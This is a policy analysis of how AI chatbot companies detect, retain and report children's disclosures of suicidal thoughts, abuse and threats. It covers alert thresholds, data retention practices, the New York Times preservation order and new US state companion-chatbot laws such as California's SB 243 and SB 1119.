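Children who expect their words to reach a parent or the police may say less. The best evidence comes from medicine. In a 1997 experiment published in the medical journal JAMA, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit. Some heard a doctor promise complete confidentiality, some heard a promise with exceptions for danger, and some heard no promise. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% of those who heard none. Students were less willing to return for another visit after the conditional promise (62%)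 than after the complete one (72%).

The students were imagining what they would do, and a doctor's office is very different from a chatbot. But promising conditional confidentiality still did better than not mentioning confidentiality, which suggests that companies should explain their rules early rather than hide them, and keep the exceptions few.

Losing trust after a crisis may matter even more. *It Would've Been So Beautiful* argues that mandatory reporting is incompatible with what adolescents need after a sexual assault. Its title comes from a survivor who wished the hospital had not had to tell the police. A girl whose hospital told the police against her wishes may not tell anyone the next time.

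Even modest deterrence would matter in the worked example. If one in ten of the 15,000 teenagers with explicit signs stopped writing about them, the software could not detect those 1,500 teenagers, as many as it misses by mistake. Nobody would notice, because their data would look the same as that of teenagers who are fine.

### Weighing false alarms against missed cases

People can die when a real danger goes unreported. An estimated 1,770 American children died from abuse and neglect in 2024, according to the National Criminal Justice Training Center, and eight people were killed after OpenAI decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge account. A company could avoid all false alarms by sending no alerts, but it would then miss every real case.

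An alert is worth sending if the chance that it is correct is greater than C ÷ (B + C), where B is the harm that a correct alert prevents and C is the harm that a false one causes. In the example with 99% specificity, there are about 7.4 false alerts for each correct one, so a correct alert must prevent at least 7.4 times as much harm as a false one causes.

Most correct alerts will not save a life. The teenager might never have attempted suicide, her mother might already have known, or the alert might have arrived too late. If one correct alert in a hundred prevents a death, there will be about 740 false alerts for each life saved. Most people would probably accept 740 awkward conversations between parents and children to save a life, but they would be much less likely to accept 740 visits by armed police.

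For suicidal thoughts, then, more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence. A crisis referral does very little harm to a child who doesn't need it, so a chatbot can offer one on weak evidence, as long as it doesn't do so constantly. That low threshold matters most for vague statements. Hanson's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user wrote of wondering about death lately, and the model treated it as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Asking how the user was feeling would have been a good reply even if she really was interested in philosophy. Alerting her parents on that evidence would be excessive, and sending emergency services should require imminent risk.

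Alerting a violent father to his daughter's disclosure is unsafe at any threshold, because even a correct alert would reach the person she is accusing. Child protection is a better recipient, and a child's plain statement about her own father is stronger evidence than much of what hotlines receive. But reporting vague signs of neglect would produce many weak reports, mostly about poor families. Before any report, it would be better for a person to ask the child some questions, including whether she wants to give her name.

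Threats to others raise the hardest problem, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that 100 of the 10 million teenagers were seriously planning an attack in a given week, which is probably far too many. Software with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 90 of them along with about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of its alerts about signs of suicidal planning. Referring everyone flagged to the police would lead to thousands of needless visits a week, but a threshold strict enough to avoid them could miss someone who mentions no date or target. A company can reduce this conflict by setting a low threshold for having a trained person read the conversation and a much higher one for calling the police. A 14-year-old's remark that she wants to hurt a classmate would be enough for a trained person to read the conversation but not, by itself,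 for a call to the police.

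## Who keeps the record of a child's disclosure, and for how long?

Every safety alarm leaves records, even a false one. If a 14-year-old tells ChatGPT that her father hits her and that she has thought of ending her life, she can delete the conversation the next morning, but that will not remove every record of it. By then, her words may have led to a safety flag, a reviewer's notes, an alert on a parent's phone and perhaps a report to the authorities.

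### One disclosure, several records

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that the company keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. The chat disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The 30-day limit does not apply if OpenAI needs the chat for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account. If she uploaded a photograph of a bruise and it was saved to her ChatGPT library, it stays there after she deletes the chat, and she has to delete it separately.

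It is much less clear what happens to the flag and the reviewer's notes. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems, with limited access to user information and a duty of confidentiality, but it appears to publish no retention period for what they write. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to keep content or accounts that it has banned for breaking its rules, and doesn't state a period for that either. The policy also says OpenAI doesn't process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. This seems inconsistent with using software to look for suicidal distress, unless a safety flag doesn't count as a characteristic.

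According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parental alert may briefly describe the type of concern, any action taken against the account and some sources of support. OpenAI's support staff will not give parents a transcript, even on request. But an alert sent by email or text stays on the parent's phone even if the child deletes the conversation. If OpenAI makes a police referral, the police also have their own copy, which they keep under their own rules.

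Other companies publish different periods, in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

| Company | Ordinary chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Minors' chats in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for safety or legal reasons; no period given | Yes by default for linked teens, unless a parent turns it off |
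| Google (Gemini) | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns activity history off | Up to three years after human review, even if the user deletes the chat | Not for under-13s; unclear for ages 13 to 17 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking its rules; up to seven for the safety scores | Adults only |

In July, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) that its alerts about suicide and self-harm were live in four countries, including the United States. Staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and if a teen's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. This cautious policy will create records about many teenagers who were never in danger, but Meta does not say in the announcement how long it keeps these records. Character.AI also appears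 to publish no specific retention period for flagged chats.

OpenAI and Anthropic keep chats longer mainly when users break their rules, so a girl's message that her father hits her would probably be erased within 30 days of her deleting it. If she also threatened a classmate and OpenAI closed her account, it could keep the threats for years, even after the message that might help protect her was gone.

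Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. This protects a child's privacy, but a reviewer who reads about a beating may be unable to identify the child.

### Training on what children write

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading developers and found that all six trained on users' chats by default. Four appeared to train on children's chats, and some kept chats indefinitely. The study relied on the text of the policies, some of which have changed since.

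When Google opened Gemini to children under 13, it said it would not train on their chats, according to Android Authority's *Google Gemini is coming for your children*. These children also cannot use the setting that saves activity. If Google treats them like older users who have turned that setting off, it keeps their chats for only 72 hours.

When a parent links their ChatGPT account to a teen's, the parent controls whether OpenAI trains its models on the teen's chats. The setting is on by default, and the teen cannot change it while the accounts are linked. A teen who doesn't want OpenAI to train on a disclosure has to either ask the parent to turn the setting off, which may mean explaining why, or unlink the accounts, which notifies the parent.

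### Reasons to keep a record and reasons to delete it

Software can't connect a child's remark in March with another in April if the company has deleted the first. ChatGPT's alerts already seem to depend on an account's history. A 72-hour limit like Google's protects a child's privacy well but leaves little chance of noticing a pattern that develops over weeks.

Companies also need records to show that they acted. Hanson notes that most of the new chatbot laws on suicide require operators to report aggregate figures on crisis referrals. A company can count referrals without keeping the conversations, but an auditor needs at least a sample of them to check the count. Families who sue, such as those from Tumbler Ridge, need records too.

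The argument for deleting the record is that it could harm the child. A thief could steal it, a parent could find it, or a lawyer could use it against her in court. A woman of 20 who recovered from a bad year at 14 may also not want a company to have a file on it. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* puts safety before privacy for teenagers. That may justify reading a worrying chat right away, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the chat for ten years.

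False alarms strengthen the case for deletion. In the invented example of 10 million teenagers and software with 99% specificity, a company that kept every flag for two years would hold more than 10 million false ones at any time.

But deletion can also hurt the child. A father who takes his daughter's phone can delete the chat in which she accused him, and in 30 days the company's copy may be gone too.

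### What the law says about keeping and deleting

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is the main federal privacy law for children, but it covers only those under 13. It applies to services aimed at them and to other services that know a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025, and most of the changes became binding on April 22, 2026. A company may keep a child's personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which it was collected, and never indefinitely. The company must also publish a written policy with a timeframe for deletion. The rule sets no maximum period, so a company could still choose a long one if it could justify it.

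COPPA was designed to put parents in control, so it gives them the right to review what a service has collected from their child and to have it deleted. This works badly if the child accuses a parent, because the rule has no obvious exception for, say, a father whose 11-year-old has written that he hits her.

OpenAI says that if someone reports that a ChatGPT user is under 13, it will investigate and, if appropriate, delete the user's data. That is the right result for most children, but if a child has disclosed abuse only to ChatGPT, deletion could destroy the only record of the disclosure.

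The 14-year-old is too old for COPPA, but state laws on health data may protect her. The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, generally covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, not a chatbot that someone uses on her own. Washington's My Health My Data Act is broader and covers conclusions about a person's health that a company draws from other information. Hanson argues that this includes an algorithm's conclusion about a user's mental state. Connecticut's privacy law also restricts the use of inferred health data. A flag reading "possible suicide risk" could therefore be health data even if the girl never mentioned a diagnosis.

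Under Washington's law, a company needs consent to collect such data unless it is necessary for a service the user has asked for. The law also makes exceptions for preventing fraud, security incidents and illegal activity. The exception for illegal activity might cover a threat to a classmate, but it does not cover suicidal thoughts, because suicide is not a crime. A company could argue that a safety check is part of the chatbot service. That seems reasonable, but legislators who want companies to look for suicide risk would do better to say so in the privacy law. Users can also demand that a company delete their data, and a company that erased the chat but kept the flag would probably not have complied.

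By contrast, when a provider reports apparent child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, federal law requires it to preserve the contents of the report for one year. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this from 90 days, which gives police more time to request the evidence. The provider must also preserve other reasonably accessible files that give context, and may keep the material longer to combat child exploitation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the company keeps images flagged as possible abuse material even for business customers whose data it otherwise does not store. A boy who uploads a nude picture that someone is using to blackmail him therefore cannot have it erased immediately, although keeping it may help police catch the blackmailer. No equivalent rule requires providers to preserve a child's account of being beaten.

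### A copyright lawsuit that stopped deletion

A court can override a company's deletion policy for reasons unrelated to children. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs, which might show it reproducing their articles, and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

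In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but she asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, she still had no clear answer. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted," including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete.

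OpenAI said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not the versions for large businesses and universities. It also covered developers' use of OpenAI's models, unless they had an agreement that nothing would be stored. Teenagers with ordinary accounts had no exemption. If a girl deleted a disclosure in June 2025, it disappeared from her screen, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

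OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That may be true, but other users delete chats because they are ashamed, or afraid of who might read them.

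The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve new chats on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. In October, Lightcap's updated post described the stored data as dating from April to September 2025. The data probably starts before the order because chats that users deleted in April had not yet been erased in mid-May.

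The court has ordered OpenAI to hand over chat logs as well as preserve them. In January 2026 Stein upheld orders to produce 20 million de-identified conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang relied on: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of logs available, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the data. A sample of 20 million probably includes some children's conversations unless OpenAI filtered them out. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

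The case also shows why companies hesitate to delete anything after being sued. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs.

### How other records of a disclosure work

Therapists keep records much longer than 30 days. In California, a psychologist must keep a child's file at least until the child turns 25. HIPAA generally lets parents see a minor's health records, but a therapist who reasonably believes a parent is abusing the child may refuse that parent access. If the therapist keeps session notes separate from the main record, neither the parent nor the child has a federal right to read them. Patients can ask for corrections to the main record and add a statement of disagreement if the therapist refuses.

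School records are more open to parents. Under FERPA, parents can inspect a minor's education records within 45 days of asking, and a violent parent keeps that right unless a court order or another law has removed it. A counselor's private notes are exempt if she uses them only as a memory aid and shows them to nobody. Once she files a report about a student's suicidal thoughts, the parents can probably read it. Parents can also challenge an inaccurate record, ask for a hearing and, if they lose, attach their own statement. These rights pass to the student at 18.

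Child protection files are confidential, though parents under investigation can often see part of them. States that take CAPTA money must promptly remove unsubstantiated cases from any records used for background checks. The agency may still keep these cases in its own files, because a third unproven report about a family may be more significant than the first. New York seals unfounded reports and destroys them after ten years.

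These systems have faults, but each has a known keeper, rules on who can see the records and a procedure for at least some disputes about accuracy. A girl flagged by a chatbot company may not know that the flag exists. OpenAI's privacy policy says users may have a right to correct their data, depending on where they live, but she would struggle to use that right to dispute a reviewer's note she has never seen.

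### Courts can read the chats

What a patient tells a therapist in treatment is usually privileged, meaning a court cannot normally force either of them to reveal it. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized this privilege for federal cases in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), which protected a police officer's conversations with a clinical social worker. The privilege has exceptions. In California, for example, it does not apply if a patient under 16 appears to be the victim of a crime and disclosure is in the child's best interests.

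Psychotherapist-patient privilege requires a licensed professional, so it doesn't cover a chat with a bot, even one that resembles therapy. Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege," according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. No American legislature or court appears to have created one for children's disclosures.

Suppose the girl's father is on trial for hitting her. His lawyer may want to search her chats for contradictions. If she once wrote "I was joking, forget it," the lawyer could read that to the jury. A judge can refuse a request that is too broad or keep the chats out of public view, but neither protection is as strong as a privilege.

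The lawyer could seek the chats from her phone or from the company. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, OpenAI generally could not give the chats' contents to a private party in response to a subpoena, and police would generally need a warrant to get them. If the act doesn't apply, it would not block private subpoenas. The chats would be safest from the lawyer if they no longer existed, but then the prosecutor couldn't use them either.

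### Crisis Text Line and Loris

A record can also be used for a purpose the child never imagined. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded and partly owned. Loris used what it learned from the data to build software that helps customer service staff talk to customers more sympathetically.

Crisis Text Line said it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the arrangement. Neither answer satisfied the critics. A child who texts about suicide is unlikely to read long terms of service first, and agreeing to talk to a counselor is not the same as agreeing to help improve customer service. Within days, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. No texter's identity is known to have leaked, so the harm was mainly to the trust that a crisis line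 depends on.

Removing names also protects people less than it seems to. Hanson describes a dilemma for companies that want to train software to detect suicide risk. Stripping out the 18 kinds of identifier that HIPAA lists can remove the context that makes the text useful, but leaving more context in may let someone work out who wrote it. A message about a stepfather's job, a sister's illness and a fight at a small school could identify a girl without naming anyone.

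### What a rule for safety flags would have to settle

Neither a blanket 30-day limit nor permission to keep data for "safety reasons" deals with these problems. A workable rule would have to specify:

- **The records it covers.** The chat, the software's score, the reviewer's notes and the alert each need a time limit. A rule about chats alone would leave the most sensitive conclusions untouched.
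- **Different periods for different outcomes.** A flag that a reviewer dismisses could go after perhaps 90 days, long enough to notice a pattern. A case that led to an alert or a police referral might need to last several years, because a child may be an adult before she can sue or testify.
- **Permitted uses.** Staff could use a flag to protect the child, check the system's accuracy and answer a lawful demand, but not to sell advertising or train unrelated products.
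- **Who can see or delete it.** The child should be able to learn that a flag exists and add a correction. A parent should not be able to read or erase a record that accuses that parent.
- **What stops the clock.** A report to NCMEC or a court order would suspend deletion, and the company would have to tell the user unless that could endanger her or an investigation.
- **What remains afterwards.** The company could keep counts of flags, alerts and errors without keeping the children's words.

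The 90-day period is a guess, because nobody has published how far apart a child's warning signs usually occur. Companies could find out by studying the flags they already hold, ideally before deleting them.

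## What do the new laws on companion chatbots require?

State laws have begun to replace some of the companies' own rules. New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Another 16 chatbot bills became law in the first seven months of 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission.

Most of these laws require a crisis referral when a user writes about suicide or self-harm. None appears to require a company to tell child protection that a parent is beating a child, or to tell the police that a child has threatened someone.

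### California's SB 243, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers operators of any size that make a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California.

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, not how the company markets it, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or other outside topics, and simple voice assistants. JCOTS notes a concern that such exemptions could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered. OpenAI would have trouble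 claiming the productivity exemption, though, because many people use ChatGPT for other things, including emotional support.

The main duty applies to users of all ages. An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal ideation or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 when signing up should therefore still get the referral.

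Operators have three further duties to users they know are minors. They must tell the child that she is talking to AI, remind her at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct. None of these duties concerns what happens after a disclosure. Because the duties depend on what the operator "knows", companies have little reason to find out a user's age.

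From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The reports must not include personal information about users, and the office will post the data online. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it rises when a chatbot shows a hotline number to children who don't need it and falls when a chatbot misses suicidal users. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not define them.

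Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator violated SB 243 may sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not replace other legal duties, so a company cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by arguing that SB 243 required only a hotline number.

Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after legislators changed it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games.

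### The 14-year-old under SB 243

Suppose the girl lives in California and tells a companion chatbot all three things. She has expressed suicidal ideation by saying she has thought of ending her life, so the chatbot must refer her to a crisis service, whether or not she has a plan or is at imminent risk. The operator will later add her referral to its yearly total, but it does not have to tell anyone about her.

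Her other two disclosures, about her father's violence and her wish to hurt a classmate, trigger no duty under SB 243. A California teacher who learned of the father's violence and did not report it would be committing a crime.

If a chatbot failed to refer a minor to a crisis line and she then hurt herself, she could sue. She would have to show that the missing referral led to her injury, which could be difficult because there is little evidence on whether young people use the crisis lines that chatbots recommend.

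### New York's narrower definition

New York passed its law as part of the 2025 state budget, and it took effect that November. Operators must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human. The law sets no separate duties for minors. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

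New York defines an AI companion more narrowly than California does. The system must remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that remembers users but seldom asks how they feel might fall outside New York's definition.

The California Broadband & Video Association, a cable industry group, called California's definition too broad and recommended New York's when it opposed another chatbot bill, according to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The broader definition is better for disclosures because children also confide in general assistants, and a company should not be able to avoid a crisis duty by making its chatbot ask fewer questions.

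### The laws of 2026

JCOTS found that legislators in Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modeled chatbot proposals on SB 243. Most state proposals combine reminders that the chatbot is not human, a protocol for suicide and self-harm, safety reports and stricter limits for minors. State attorneys general usually enforce the laws, but Hanson notes that California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue for violations.

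States differ in how they define the signs an operator must look for and the response it must give. Oregon's SB 1546 extends detection to a user's "intent" to self-harm, which Hanson thinks will require operators to make inferences from indirect signals. For example, software might infer that a girl is suicidal if she asks how to say goodbye to her friends.

Connecticut's SB 5 will require operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" when responding to users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This could be the most demanding of the standards. A good clinician would question the 14-year-old further and help her reach a safe adult. If a court held operators to that, a hotline number would not be enough, and they might need trained people to take over some conversations. But a court could decide that clinicians expect no more from software than a prompt referral. Even the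 stricter reading would apply only to suicide and self-harm, so an operator would have no duty to report the father.

### Adam's Law and the bill it overtook

California legislators took up companion chatbots again in 2026 with two parallel bills on children's safety, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 but promised to work on another. Common Sense Media and OpenAI paused their joint ballot measure after other child safety groups objected. Both 2026 bills built on the measure's framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

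Only SB 1119 became law. AB 2023 passed the Assembly in May, but on August 30 the Senate moved it to the inactive file at the request of Senator Steve Padilla, the author of SB 1119 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on September 10. Its official short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text of the law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, is less strict. From July 1, 2027, an operator that allows children to use its companion chatbot must refer a child to a crisis service when appropriate. If it also determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

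- It can notify the parent whose account is linked to the child's, as soon as practicable, unless this would risk serious harm to the child. It must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
- It can give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar crisis line.

An operator could comply with the crisis provisions by providing a working 988 button, without alerting a parent. ChatGPT already refers users to crisis lines and sends alerts to parents, so these provisions may not change OpenAI's practice much.

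Earlier drafts would have required more alerts. In April, AB 2023 would have required operators to notify a linked parent within 24 hours if a child's account showed a "substantial risk" of harm from using the chatbot. According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 1119 shortened this to 12 hours in June. The final version dropped the fixed deadline, raised the threshold and covered only suicide and self-harm. A higher threshold should reduce false alerts, which is a reasonable trade when an alert brings in a parent. Letting operators avoid notifying the parent at all is harder to defend when a child with caring parents is planning suicide that night.

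The exception for serious harm is an improvement because alerting a parent can endanger a child. Operators must also warn children with linked accounts that a parent may receive a notice. ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact her parents, and she would have been better informed under this rule.

The exception does not apply, however, when the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify "a parent," if practicable, with no exception for a violent parent. It could notify the other parent instead, but only if it knew how to reach them. The law also does not limit a parent's existing right to request the child's personal information, which might include the chat in which the child accused that parent.

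Adam's Law also requires the operator to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, and bars it from deleting the child's account, after a parental notice of this kind or after a death or serious self-harm that the operator knows about. For a 14-year-old, those three years could end while she is still a minor. An operator that offers only the 988 button seems to have no such duty, which gives it another reason to prefer the button.

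The law requires operators to determine users' ages, using information from operating systems and app stores, or to apply the protections for children to everyone. It also requires default settings that limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and that turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Operators may still use information they need to keep a child safe, so the software should be able to connect warning signs from different conversations.

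SB 1119 places many restrictions on what chatbots may say to children, and it mentions abuse only to say that a chatbot may give a child information or resources about abuse, neglect and other unsafe circumstances. This should reassure a company worried about breaking the rule against encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support. But no one outside the conversation learns about the father as a result.

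Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over a breach of the crisis protocol, although the law sets no minimum award. Large operators must have an independent audit by January 2029, while operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue have until 2032.

Known minors may be without either law's special protections for the first half of 2027, before the new duties begin. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, and California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so this gap will occur unless another provision delays the deletion. The crisis referral will continue because it applies to everyone.

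### How the duties compare

| Law | Disclosure that triggers a duty | Whom the company must tell | Knowledge of age needed | Enforcement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | The user | None | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | The user; the state gets yearly totals from July 2027 | None for referrals | Private lawsuits | January 2026 |
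| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm; in Oregon also intent | The user | None for referrals | Includes private lawsuits | January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | The user, following clinical best practices | None for referrals | Attorney general | Enacted in 2026, with duties to follow |
| California SB 1119 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm; stronger duty if the threat is credible and imminent | The user; then a linked parent or a direct crisis-line connection | Determine age or treat everyone as a child | Prosecutors and harmed children | July 2027 |

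None of these laws requires operators to report concerns about an individual child to the police or child protection. The closest requirement is the parental notice in SB 1119, which is optional if the operator offers a direct link to a crisis line. The separate federal duty to report apparent sexual exploitation to NCMEC still applies.

The pattern probably arose because legislators were responding mainly to suicides that families blamed on chatbots, so they regulated what a chatbot writes and how it responds to a suicidal user. SB 1119 defines the harms that operators must assess as those "caused by the child's use of a companion chatbot," which does not cover a father's violence at home.

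### Proposals that would go further

Virginia's SB 796 would have required an operator to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. If that was impossible, the operator would have had to urge the user to seek help. It would also have had to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to its chatbot. The legislature did not pass the bill but sent it to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for study.

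This would have been active rescue on a large scale. Suppose two million Virginians used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.15% of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is OpenAI's estimate for all its users. OpenAI would have had to try to report 3,000 people to emergency services that week. At the rates in the earlier 988 data, counselors send emergency services to about 8,000 people a month nationwide. The 24-hour deadline is also a poor fit, because it is too long for an emergency and many people in "a mental health crisis" are not in an emergency.

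JCOTS suggested requiring protocols for violence as well as for suicide and self-harm, with crisis referrals as the example. It did not recommend a duty to call emergency services. The protocols would give an operator some duty when a girl tells a chatbot she wants to hurt a classmate, though the classmate still might not learn of the threat.

Florida's SB 482, a 2026 bill, would have addressed threats to other people by notifying parents. A child would have needed a parent's consent to open an account with a companion chatbot. The parent could then have received copies of the child's conversations, as well as prompt notices if the child expressed a desire or intent to harm herself or others. The state Senate passed the bill, but the House did not take it up in the regular session. The notices might have helped the classmate if the girl's mother had opened the account, but if her father had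 opened it, the copies would have shown him everything she had written about him.

In Canada, the Tumbler Ridge shooting led to calls for a duty to notify the police. Federal ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, urged the federal government to set a threshold for when AI companies must report threats. No such duty appears to have become law. A statute would settle whether companies have this duty, which British Columbia's lawsuit leaves to a court, but it would not have applied to OpenAI's decision in June 2025.

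### Laws on AI therapy

Utah, Illinois and Nevada instead regulate AI that offers mental health care. Their laws mainly limit what a company may sell as therapy and how it may present it.

Illinois has the strictest of the three laws. Passed in August 2025, it prohibits anyone from providing therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with a patient's consent, for some work on records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with patients. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care and bars public schools from using AI to do a counselor's mental health work with students.

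Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and limits advertising and the sale of users' health information. A company has a defense against some claims if it files a safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must include protocols for responding to a risk of harm to users or other people, which covers threats as well as suicide. Utah lets the company choose its response and does not require it to call the police.

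These laws could still affect disclosures of abuse. If a child in Illinois sees a licensed therapist instead of a therapy bot, she is talking to a mandated reporter. But many children who confide in a chatbot are not looking for therapy, or cannot get it without telling a parent. They can still confide in a general assistant that is not presented as therapy.

### Congress

The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would ban minors from AI companions and require users to verify their age. It would also prohibit chatbots that encourage minors to harm themselves or commit violence. JCOTS listed it as introduced in August 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Under a ban, children would make fewer disclosures to companion chatbots, but a child who got past the age check would be disclosing to a company that believed she was an adult.

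The House has passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours. These duties resemble those in SB 243. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

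Some senators hoped to attach other measures to the annual defense bill before the session ended. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in November that one such measure would let victims of sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. It would also penalize certain platforms that fail to report child sexual abuse material. The penalties would strengthen the existing reporting duty but would not extend it to physical abuse, such as a father's beatings.

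Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing children's claims of online harm into arbitration. The bill could matter for the state chatbot laws too, because a right to sue is worth less if the terms of service send the case to an arbitrator, who will usually decide it in private.

Federal law could also override these state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety. The SAFE BOTs Act, which JCOTS also listed as introduced, would require chatbots to refer minors to crisis lines but would block state laws on the same matters, which could cancel the stronger parts of Adam's Law. A Senate draft of a wider AI safety bill in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). However, the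 publication Transformer reported that by early December the three main proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI would all have left stronger state laws in place.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) warns that leaving the matter to the states would create a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance without protecting children well. Ambrose prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and age verification. But the states' crisis duties are similar enough that a company could probably meet most of them with one protocol. Parental controls are a weaker answer for disclosures, because they leave out children with no linked parent and those whose parent is the danger.

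### Do the laws set a workable threshold?

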